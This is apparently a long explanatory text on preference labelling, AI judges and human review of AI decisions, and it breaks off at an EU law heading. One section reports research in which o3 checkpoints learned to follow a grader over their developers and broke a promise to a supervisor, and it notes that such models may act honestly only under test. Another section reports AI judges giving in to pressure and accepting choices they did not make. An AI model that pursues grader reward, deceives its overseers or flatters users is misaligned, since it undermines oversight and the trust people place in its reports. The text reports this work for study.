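Using clicks to find errors is safer than using them as a direct reward. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built a test from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. An AI grader with web access checked the new models' answers to those prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on them than GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI notes that the conversations do not represent ordinary use. The test will also miss errors that users did not notice or were pleased to read.

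### Estimating which users pay attention

Cai and Li propose a way to filter users' choices without knowing which answers are correct. The company generates one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, and records how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer. If users who pay full attention prefer it with probability μ, then

probability of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½)

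where η, the user's attentiveness, is the share of choices made carefully, as in Liu and colleagues' model of annotators. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, and a user with an η of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time.

An algorithm similar to the Dawid-Skene method then estimates how attentiveness (η) varies among users and how attentive each user is likely to be. Suppose 80% of users have an η of 0.98 and the rest have an η of 0.2. A user who chose the stronger model in 37 of 50 comparisons is almost certainly in the attentive group, while one who chose it in 30 has only about a 38% chance of being in that group.

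Cai and Li tested a method for filtering out careless users on 400 simulated users, who each made 50 choices between two answers. A reward model made the careful choices, and the careless ones were random. They trained one model on the choices of the most attentive 80% of users and another on everyone's choices. In four comparisons, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike.

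The method needs an outside estimate of μ because a fully attentive user with a μ of 0.6 behaves exactly like a user with an η of 0.2 and a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs. With 30 pairs, an estimate of 0.74 would have a margin of error of about 0.16 either way from sampling alone.

Sincere but misleading choices are harder to filter out than random ones. Users who always reward flattery will appear attentive if the stronger model flatters more, while careful users who enjoy flattery will appear careless if it flatters less. The simulation included neither kind of user and used no clicks from real customers.

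### Models that follow the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and to pursue that, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

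1. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's automated code grader preferred one harmless coding style, such as single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured whose preference each copy followed.

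Because the preferences are reversed between the two copies, a habit of using single quotation marks cannot explain the result if both copies follow the grader. The researchers repeated the test with other coding styles, and with users or a fictional European law in place of OpenAI's leadership.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. Their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so generally better recall of the documents is unlikely to explain the trend. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

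The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. When the documents described leaders who wanted honesty and a grader that rewarded finishing the task, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When those preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

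This tendency could make grading errors more damaging. A model that has only learned to write long refund replies may do so only in similar conversations, but one that has learned to look for whatever its grader rewards could repeat the mistake on subjects that no annotator judged. It could also behave honestly during a test because it expects the test to reward honesty, so a good result would be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers have begun to monitor for signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers cases in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade it.

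The experiment covers a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and training on fictional documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The grader in those documents was an automated program that scored code, and no one has tested whether a model would pursue the approval of annotators or customers in the same way.

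## Using AI to label in place of people

A language model can label a short text for about a tenth of a cent, so developers increasingly use AI judges for work that human annotators used to do. But an AI judge makes its own errors and repeats them across every item it labels.

### From a prompt to a training label

To get a preference label from an AI judge, a developer writes a prompt containing the customer's message, the two answers and a standard for choosing between them. The standard can be a single question, a rubric or a list of written principles. For the broken headphones, one principle might be "Prefer the reply that promises only what the shop will do."

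1. The judge compares the answers and ends with "A" or "B". The developer can also read off how probable the model made each letter and record, say, an 80% preference for A.
2. The developer repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order.
3. If the verdict changes, the developer drops the pair or records a tie. Otherwise the verdict becomes a preference label.

Developers train on AI labels just as they do on human ones, unless they use the AI judge's scores directly as the reward, as DeepSeek does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes training on AI labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another with the probability that an AI does. The outcome depends on how closely the two probabilities match.

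The approach dates from 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI. A model trained only to be helpful wrote answers, criticised them against a set of written principles and revised them. In a second phase, an AI evaluator chose one answer from each pair, and the team trained a reward model on its choices. Researchers call this phase reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee and colleagues compared it with human feedback in 2023 and found similar results, according to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026).

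Most developers now combine human and AI labels. Often, people write the standard, label a small set of examples and check a sample of the results, while AI judges do most of the labelling.

### Repeatability and accuracy

AI judges can be far more repeatable than people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score each of 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Abercrombie and colleagues found that crowdworkers labelling difficult texts repeated only 74% of their labels, although they had far fewer options.

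The scores nevertheless correlated only weakly with the average score from nine people (0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen), and Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Asking Llama again would not have helped, because it would almost always have given the same score. Both models are old and small, so the result shows that a model's scores can be consistent but inaccurate, but it does not show how accurate a current judge is.

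*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of comparisons with human verdicts, the judges matched people on 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called ties. That is at least as high as the agreement between annotators in early preference data, though on different pairs. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, accuracy ranged from 65% for Qwen 3 8B to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who picked a judge by its MT-Bench score could easily miss this difference in accuracy.

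Two of the judges gave highly repeatable verdicts, but the order of the answers strongly influenced their choices. Norman and colleagues showed the judges every pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time. If it declared no ties, position alone must have decided at least 38% of its pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position 62.5% of the time, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no position bias.

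Reversing the order exposes a position bias but not a factual error. If the shop's judge wrongly treats the refund period as sixty days, it will approve the same false promise whenever the question comes up.

How well AI judges match people also depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), AI judges agreed with the combined labels of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.84. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges and three people rated how comprehensive legal analyses were. The AI judges agreed with each other much more than the people did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but their ratings correlated only weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

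The AI judges' weak result on the legal task is partly due to the human ratings they were compared with. The three people agreed so little that their average rating is mostly noise, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5. The AI judges fell short of that, but by less than it appears from the raw figures.

### Hate speech on TikTok

A more practical test of AI labels is how well a system trained on them works. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues ran this test in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (April 2026), using German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The task was to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

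An AI filter selected 25,974 comments about immigration, and six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of them. The researchers used the 1,200 comments labelled by at least three people for development and testing, and the 3,800 labelled by one person for training. Two AI models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled all 25,974 comments. People and models both answered whether each comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

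The researchers then trained four small classifiers on each set of labels, ten times each, and compared their output with the human majority. The table shows the four classifiers' average macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Training labels from | Number of labels | Labelling cost | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.75 |
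| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | Ran on own hardware | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5 | About 24,700 | Ran on own hardware | 0.74 |

GPT-5.2's labels were about as useful as the same number of human labels. A larger set of GPT-5.2 labels did better than the human labels on three of the four classifiers, but the human labels still scored higher on the fourth, 0.740 to 0.718.

Hakimi and colleagues report a cost of 8.3 cents per human label and 0.1 cents per GPT-5.2 label. The human figure is somewhat too high for the training data. They divided the total bill of $416 by 5,000 comments, but the crowdworkers gave about 8,150 judgements, because each comment kept for testing received several judgements. At 5.1 cents per judgement, the 3,800 training labels cost about $194. The large AI set therefore cost about a seventh as much as the human one, rather than the tenth they report.

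The results do not show that individual AI labels were better. The crowdworkers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged. Each human training label came from one person, and people disagreed a lot on this task (alpha of 0.43 to 0.49), so three human labels per comment might have produced a better classifier, at three times the price.

GPT-5.2 also flagged more of the pool when asked a single overall question (30.2%) than when asked the two separate questions (21.8%). Humans flagged 21.7% of the evaluation set. People had also struggled with a single question in a pilot, where their agreement was low (kappa of 0.18).

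The classifiers differed more in their errors than in their scores. Those trained on human labels wrongly flagged 2.13 comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was 2.15 for those trained on the large GPT-5.2 set and 3.23 for those trained on Qwen3.5 labels. Both models also flagged a larger share of comments about border control than people did, by 49 and 55 percentage points.

Training on AI labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to a moderator would therefore miss more of the errors if its classifier were trained on AI labels.

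All these comparisons still used people's labels as the standard. An expert who relabelled 120 of the evaluation comments agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them, so the standard is reasonable but imperfect.

### Telling a judge that it chose the other answer

Wu tested whether AI judges stand by their verdicts, as a counterpart to the experiment in which people rarely noticed a swapped choice. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs from Anthropic's data and explained their choices. Wu then continued the conversation in one of three ways:

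- In the false-choice test, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.
- In the pressure test, Wu named the model's choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked it to reconsider.
- In the control, Wu named the choice correctly and asked the model to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted a falsely attributed choice as their own in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first described one answer as unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu presented that answer as the model's own choice, it described the same answer as focused and clear.

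Some models seem to have caught the error only by rereading their own explanation. When Wu had them answer with only "A" or "B" at first, four models accepted the false choice significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement, so not all AI judges have this weakness.

Social pressure worked on almost all of the models. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models with valid data, even though Wu had offered no argument. A coding error invalidated this test for the other two models.

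These rates do not show whether people or AI judges are more consistent. The models could reread both answers, while the people saw only the swapped one, and Wu put no people under pressure. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, are no longer current, and newer judges may behave differently.

An ordinary labelling run ends with the AI judge's first verdict, so nobody has a chance to pressure it into changing its answer. The risk arises when someone questions a label afterwards. If a member of the shop's staff writes "Surely B was better?" and the judge agrees, that agreement is very weak evidence that B was better. It is safer to repeat the comparison in a new conversation without hinting at the desired answer.

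### AI labels guided by human examples

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025), which introduced a family of reward models, used a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of AI labels.

1. AI models describe each pair of answers: the type of task, how subjective the choice is and what a good answer needs.
2. Annotators label some of the pairs with the help of these notes, search engines and AI assistants. The final decision is theirs.
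3. The developers train a reward model on AI labels and test it on the human ones. Software then looks for unlabelled pairs that resemble the ones it got wrong.
4. For each of these new pairs, the software retrieves up to eight similar pairs that people have labelled and adds them to the AI judges' prompt. Several models vote on the label.
5. The new labels go into the next reward model, and the cycle repeats.

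Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at 10 to 70 cents each. After eight rounds, an automatic stage extended the data to 26 million pairs without further human labelling. The number of human labels was about 0.4% of the final number of pairs.

To compare methods, the developers relabelled pairs from the human-checked set and measured agreement with the original labels.

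| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison favours the mixed methods, because people using AI tools made the labels that served as the correct answers. The developers removed exact duplicates, but retrieval may still have helped by putting a nearly identical pair in the prompt, from which the model could copy the answer.

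The reward models' benchmark scores are better evidence. In an early round, filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. But the people needed support. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had notes and the full set of tools raised it by 3.2. The AI judges were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between AI and people may have narrowed since.

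### Routing items by uncertainty

A mixed system can also choose who labels each item. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a person. It gives each item an uncertainty score, such as 1 minus the average probability that the model assigned to each piece of text it wrote. Items that score below a lower threshold go to the fast model, those between the two thresholds go to the reasoning model, and those above the upper threshold go to a person.

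Raising either threshold saves money and lets more errors through. HyPAC sets both from a calibration sample.

1. The developer draws items at random from the data, and both models label all of them.
2. People label a random 90% of the sample. HyPAC treats their labels as correct.
3. For every pair of thresholds on a grid, the system calculates what the error rate would have been. Each observed error counts as 1/0.9 errors, to make up for the items without a human label.
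4. It adds a margin for bad luck in the sample:

   upper bound = estimated error + 1.645 × s / √m

Here m is the number of calibration items, and s is the standard deviation of their weighted errors. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The system then picks the cheapest pair of thresholds whose upper bound is within the developer's limit.

Suppose the error limit is 5% and people label all 300 items in a calibration sample. Nine errors give an estimate of 3.0% and an upper bound of 4.6%, which passes, but a tenth error raises the bound to just over 5%. The stated guarantee is that, with at least 95% probability, thresholds chosen this way keep the error on new items within the limit.

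On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, HyPAC saved 78.5% of the cost of human labelling with an average error of 4.0%. Savings on four other benchmarks ranged from 46% to 86%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed price of a human label, which Zeng and colleagues set equal to the cost of 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer they allowed. They used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labellers.

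The 78.5% also leaves out the calibration labels. The experiment used 300 of the 500 problems for calibration, about 270 of them with "human" labels, and measured the saving on the other 200. Over all 500, the saving would be about 36%. But calibration is done only once, so with 10,000 similar problems the overall saving would be about 76%. The task was also easy to automate, since the reasoning model alone solved 96% of the problems.

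The guarantee no longer holds when new items differ from the calibration sample. If the shop calibrates on complaints about headphones and then starts selling furniture, it has to calibrate again. Zeng and colleagues tested a mild version of this change using increasingly altered photographs. The error stayed within the limit, but the saving fell from 41% to 21%.

It can also fail on familiar items. The formula for the upper bound is exact only for very large samples, and in the researchers' own tests the error sometimes exceeded the limit more often than the guarantee allows. They offer stricter formulas that avoid this but save less. The search for the thresholds that save the most is another weak point. The proof makes no correction for trying many combinations, on the grounds that the error rises with each threshold. That argument works for one threshold, but with two, many different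 combinations lie just beyond the limit, and the chance that at least one of them passes by luck can exceed 5%.

Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error, so all the mistakes could fall on one group of customers. That error is also measured against human labels, so if the people who labeled the calibration sample misread the refund rule, HyPAC will treat their misreading as correct.

### A budget for 10,000 items

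Suppose the shop has 10,000 replies to label as harmful or safe. An AI judge labels all of them, and people relabel the 1,000 it was least certain about. Assume the judge is wrong on 30% of those 1,000 and 5% of the other 9,000, while crowdworkers are wrong on 20% and 10%. The judge alone would make 300 + 450 = 750 errors. When people relabel the uncertain 1,000, the total falls to 200 + 450 = 650.

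In practice the shop does not know the 5% figure and can learn it only by auditing a random sample of the remaining 9,000 replies. The sample has to include replies on which the judge was confident, because routing misses confident errors. The auditors must also work without AI help. Employers often forbid such help but cannot easily prevent it.

An audit by one crowdworker per reply would greatly overstate the judge's error rate. In a sample of 400 replies, the judge has mislabeled 20, or 5%. The crowdworkers catch 18 of these errors but also wrongly dispute 38 of the 380 correct labels. They disagree with the judge on 56 labels in total, so its error rate appears to be 14%. The shop therefore needs someone who knows the rules to settle those 56 cases, at $2 each.

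| Step | Replies | Price per reply | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge labels everything | 10,000 | $0.001 | $10 |
| People relabel the uncertain tenth | 1,000 | $0.083 | $83 |
| People audit a random sample of the rest | 400 | $0.083 | $33 |
| An expert settles the disagreements | 56 | $2.00 | $112 |
| Total | | | $238 |

Having one person label every reply would cost $830. The mixed system costs 71% less, including the audit, which accounts for more than half of its cost. The 18 confirmed errors give an estimated error rate of 4.5%, with a plausible range of 2.9% to 7.0%, or about 260 to 630 of the 9,000 labels. Halving the width of that range would take an audit four times as large.

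A random sample can miss problems in a small category. If 1% of the replies concern product recalls, the audit will contain about four of them. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow the norms of research integrity, addressed this by drawing 200 responses from each of five kinds of prompt for three people to check. The AI judges agreed least with the people on prompts with a hidden purpose, and the people also agreed least with each other on those prompts. A shop that samples this way has to weight each category by its true share of replies before calculating an overall error rate.

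The audit can also correct totals. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies how to combine a few human labels with many cheap AI labels that may be biased in one direction. In a simple version, if the judge called 12% of the audited replies harmful but only 9% are harmful according to the settled labels, the shop can subtract three percentage points from the judge's figure for the other replies. This improves the estimate of how many replies are harmful, but does not show which individual labels are wrong.

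If most of the confirmed errors have one cause, such as a misread warranty rule, the shop can correct the prompt and have the judge relabel the 9,000 replies for $9. It should then audit a fresh sample, because the new prompt was written to fix the mistakes found in the old sample.

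## Choosing which live decisions a person should review

A shop can correct a wrong label before training on it, but a wrong decision in a running product reaches the customer straight away. People can check only some of the product's decisions. In the examples below, the shop's assistant decides warranty claims alone unless it escalates them to a reviewer, who sees the proposed decision and can change it.

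### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when the expected saving is larger than the cost:

p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, L is the cost of the error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and c is the cost of the review. A review is worth its cost when p is greater than c / (L × d). If a wrong decision costs $200, a review costs $2 and reviewers catch 90% of errors, the threshold is 2 / (200 × 0.9), so the shop should review any claim with more than a 1.1% chance of error. If reviewers catch only 15% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.7%.

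Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they do this to a share f of the correct ones, at a cost of H each time, the rule becomes

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × H

With f at 2% and H at $200, the two thresholds rise to 3.3% and 17.6%. Even a small f matters because most decisions are correct. Among 1,000 claims, each with a 2% chance of error, reviewers who catch 90% of errors would correct 18 of the 20 mistakes but introduce about 20 new ones, so review would leave the shop slightly worse off even if it cost nothing.

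Improving the reviewers can help as much as improving the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible errors in US food-benefit payments for people to check. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target. When they corrected all of them, 21 did. The number was also 21 when reviewers corrected 80% of the real errors flagged and the AI found every detectable error. Failed corrections took up reviewers' time without preventing any payment errors.

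### Calibrated confidence

The rule requires an estimate of p for each claim. Many systems use the model's confidence score and escalate when it falls below a threshold. This works only if the score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that decisions scored 90% are right 90% of the time.

To check calibration, the shop can group past claims by score and have someone who knows the warranty rules audit a random sample from each group. Suppose the assistant scored 1,000 claims at 99%, which implies ten errors, but the audit suggests there were 50. These claims fall just below the threshold for review at a 1% error rate, but at the audit's estimate of 5%, each $2 review would save $9 on average.

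A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which claims a person should review. If an assistant scores every claim at 95% and is right on 95% of them, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use them to find the errors. The score also has to be lower for wrong decisions than for right ones.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence score. For each system, the researchers used one set of cases to find the policy that met a reliability target with the least human review, then tested that policy on cases they had held back.

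Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's scores identified its errors more accurately.

### Learning to defer

Low confidence is a good reason to escalate a claim only if a person would do better. Suppose the assistant has a 70% chance of judging a photograph of a damaged circuit board correctly, but the shop's reviewers are right on such photographs only 60% of the time. The assistant should decide that claim itself. If it has a 90% chance of correctly interpreting a letter about two mixed-up orders and reviewers have a 99% chance, it should escalate, even though it is more confident about the letter.

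Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate both chances. The developer trains a model on past cases for which the machine's answer, a person's answer and the correct answer are all known. If m is the machine's chance of being right and q is the person's, the system escalates when

(q − m) × L > c

The expected gain from reviewing the letter is 0.09 × $200 = $18, well above the $2 cost of review. This calculation is equivalent to the earlier rule if overturning a correct decision costs as much as leaving an error in place, because q − m is the chance that the reviewer fixes an error minus the chance that they introduce one.

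The necessary data can be hard to collect because a running system records people's decisions only on the cases it escalates, and these may show little about how people would handle the rest. People may also work differently when the mix of cases changes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that earlier methods ignored such changes in people's effort and beliefs.

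### When reviewers are scarce

The number of reviewers often sets the threshold. Suppose the shop handles 5,000 claims a day and 600 of them have more than a 1.1% chance of error, but its two reviewers can check only 280. The shop should rank the claims by expected saving and review the top 280. If the last claim on that list has a 4% chance of error, 4% becomes the working threshold.

Reviewing that last claim costs $2 and saves $7.20 on average. The next claims on the list would save nearly as much, so the shop should hire another reviewer. If it keeps only two reviewers, a sale that doubles the number of claims will raise the threshold further, and the assistant will start deciding claims that a person would have checked the week before.

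Ranking decisions by expected saving can give a very different order from ranking them by confidence. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, reviewing a claim for a $2,000 television with a 2% chance of error saves $36 on average, while reviewing a claim for a $20 cable with a 20% chance of error saves $3.60. The television claim therefore ranks higher by expected saving, even though it is less likely to contain an error.

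### An image router at Wayfair

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a router that the online retailer Wayfair built to check product photographs. In the production task, the system decides whether a photograph can be the main image for a product. The photograph must satisfy all eleven rules, such as "no added text" and "the product is the main focus".

Either of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite can make the decision. The direct version answers immediately, and the reasoning version works through the problem first, which costs more. The router is a small separate model trained on 6,550 photographs that people had already checked.

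1. The router estimates the chance that each version will be right and the chance that both will be wrong.
2. If the chance of a double failure is too high, or neither version is likely enough to be right, a person decides.
3. Otherwise, the router uses the reasoning version only if the expected gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost.

The developers used 1,403 other photographs to choose the thresholds for the second step, with a review budget of just under 20%. They then tested the system on 1,405 new ones.

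| Zone | Who decides | Share of photographs | Direct version right | Reasoning version right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Direct version | 40.6% | 76.7% | 78.6% | 12.8% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning version | 37.7% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguity | Person | 21.7% | 39.7% | 33.8% | 50.8% |

The whole system was 82.8% accurate, compared with 68.0% for the direct version alone and 69.3% for the reasoning version alone. Sending the same share of photographs to people at random would have given about 75%, so the router's selection improved accuracy. Without human review, even picking the better version for every photograph would have reached only 79.1%.

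However, the 82.8% figure counts every human decision as correct. On the photographs the system decided alone, it was right about 78% of the time, leaving roughly 240 errors among 1,100 decisions. If reviewers were right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 80.7%. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that human labels can be inconsistent, especially on subjective rules. Those are also the rules the models get wrong. Both versions misjudged whether the product was the main focus in 17.4% of photographs, but they never both failed on objective rules such as "no added text".

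A simpler router that used the models' own confidence scores did almost as well, reaching 82.0% with 20.0% of photographs reviewed. The new router's higher review rate could explain about half of its lead. Its clearer advantage was cost. Excluding reviewers' pay, it saved 66% of the reasoning expense, compared with 55% for the simpler router. However, the new router exceeded its review budget on the new photographs by 1.7 percentage points, which would mean 17,000 more reviews for every million products.

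### Automation bias

Reviewers who see a machine's proposed decision may accept it without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The bias lowers d, the share of errors that reviewers catch.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

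If the shop's reviewers caught errors at those reduced rates, its threshold for review would be 5.1% with the inexperienced group and 2.2% with the experienced one. The experiment does not show how often radiologists make such mistakes at work, because the experiment's suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real systems and no patient depended on the ratings.

People can also miss a problem because a machine failed to flag it. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

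Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from wrong to right in 29. The 560 include cases where the AI was correct, so the rate after bad advice must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

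*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias in 9.0% of responses from the general public and 3.9% from cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The experiment measured only whether people followed incorrect advice, so it could not detect the kind of oversight seen in the breast-screening readers.

Small features of the review screen can affect how many errors people correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people checked values that an AI had extracted. They made fewer corrections when they had to type the right value as well as flag the error. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but a bonus payment made no meaningful difference. The shop should therefore make correcting a decision as easy as accepting it.

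Evidence on whether people trust machines more than colleagues is mixed. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the participants, more than 1,300 Greek teachers, accepted unfairly harsh scores more often when they were labelled as AI-generated. But Sánchez cites an experiment in which incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

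As a system improves, its remaining errors may become harder to notice. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes how reviewers lose concentration when they check a system every day and find nothing wrong. Users of coding agents have a similar problem with repeated approval requests. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a training exercise full of them may therefore catch a much smaller share in daily work. The shop could measure the real rate by occasionally adding a known error to the review queue and stopping that decision before it reaches a customer.

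### When people and machines do worse together

People working with an accurate model can make worse decisions than the model makes alone. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those using ordinary reference material scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians failed to benefit, and written cases are simpler than real patients.

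Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used a fact-checking experiment to work out which decisions to automate. Participants saw a calibrated AI estimate of the probability that a statement was true, then judged whether it was true or false. The researchers compared how often participants were right at each level of AI confidence with how often the AI would have been right alone.

When the AI was confident, people who saw its estimate were less accurate than the AI. They relied too much on their own judgement and made less effort. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases had almost no benefit. The researchers then tested five policies on participants, and each performed within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted.

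These participants relied on the machine too little, while the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment relied on it too much. A reviewer can make both mistakes, because avoiding either one requires telling good advice from bad. In an earlier experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The best arrangement usually gave a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

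Human review can also become less valuable as models improve. In the fact-checking experiment, which used GPT-4o, both people and the AI contributed to the best policy. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. They based this estimate on the earlier participants' results and did not test new participants.

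### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence for combining people and machines comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

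Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 29% more than the 5.0 found without it.

The final results cover cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These interval cancers include those that radiologists missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the following:

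| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

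The rise in sensitivity needs a similar qualification, because it may come partly from finding cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have helped many of the women, but Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

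Even with these limits, the trial is good evidence that radiologists can read many low-risk mammograms once instead of twice without missing more cancers. It tested the risk scores and the marked areas together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in screening than in general diagnosis because a radiologist can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly.

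### What EU law requires

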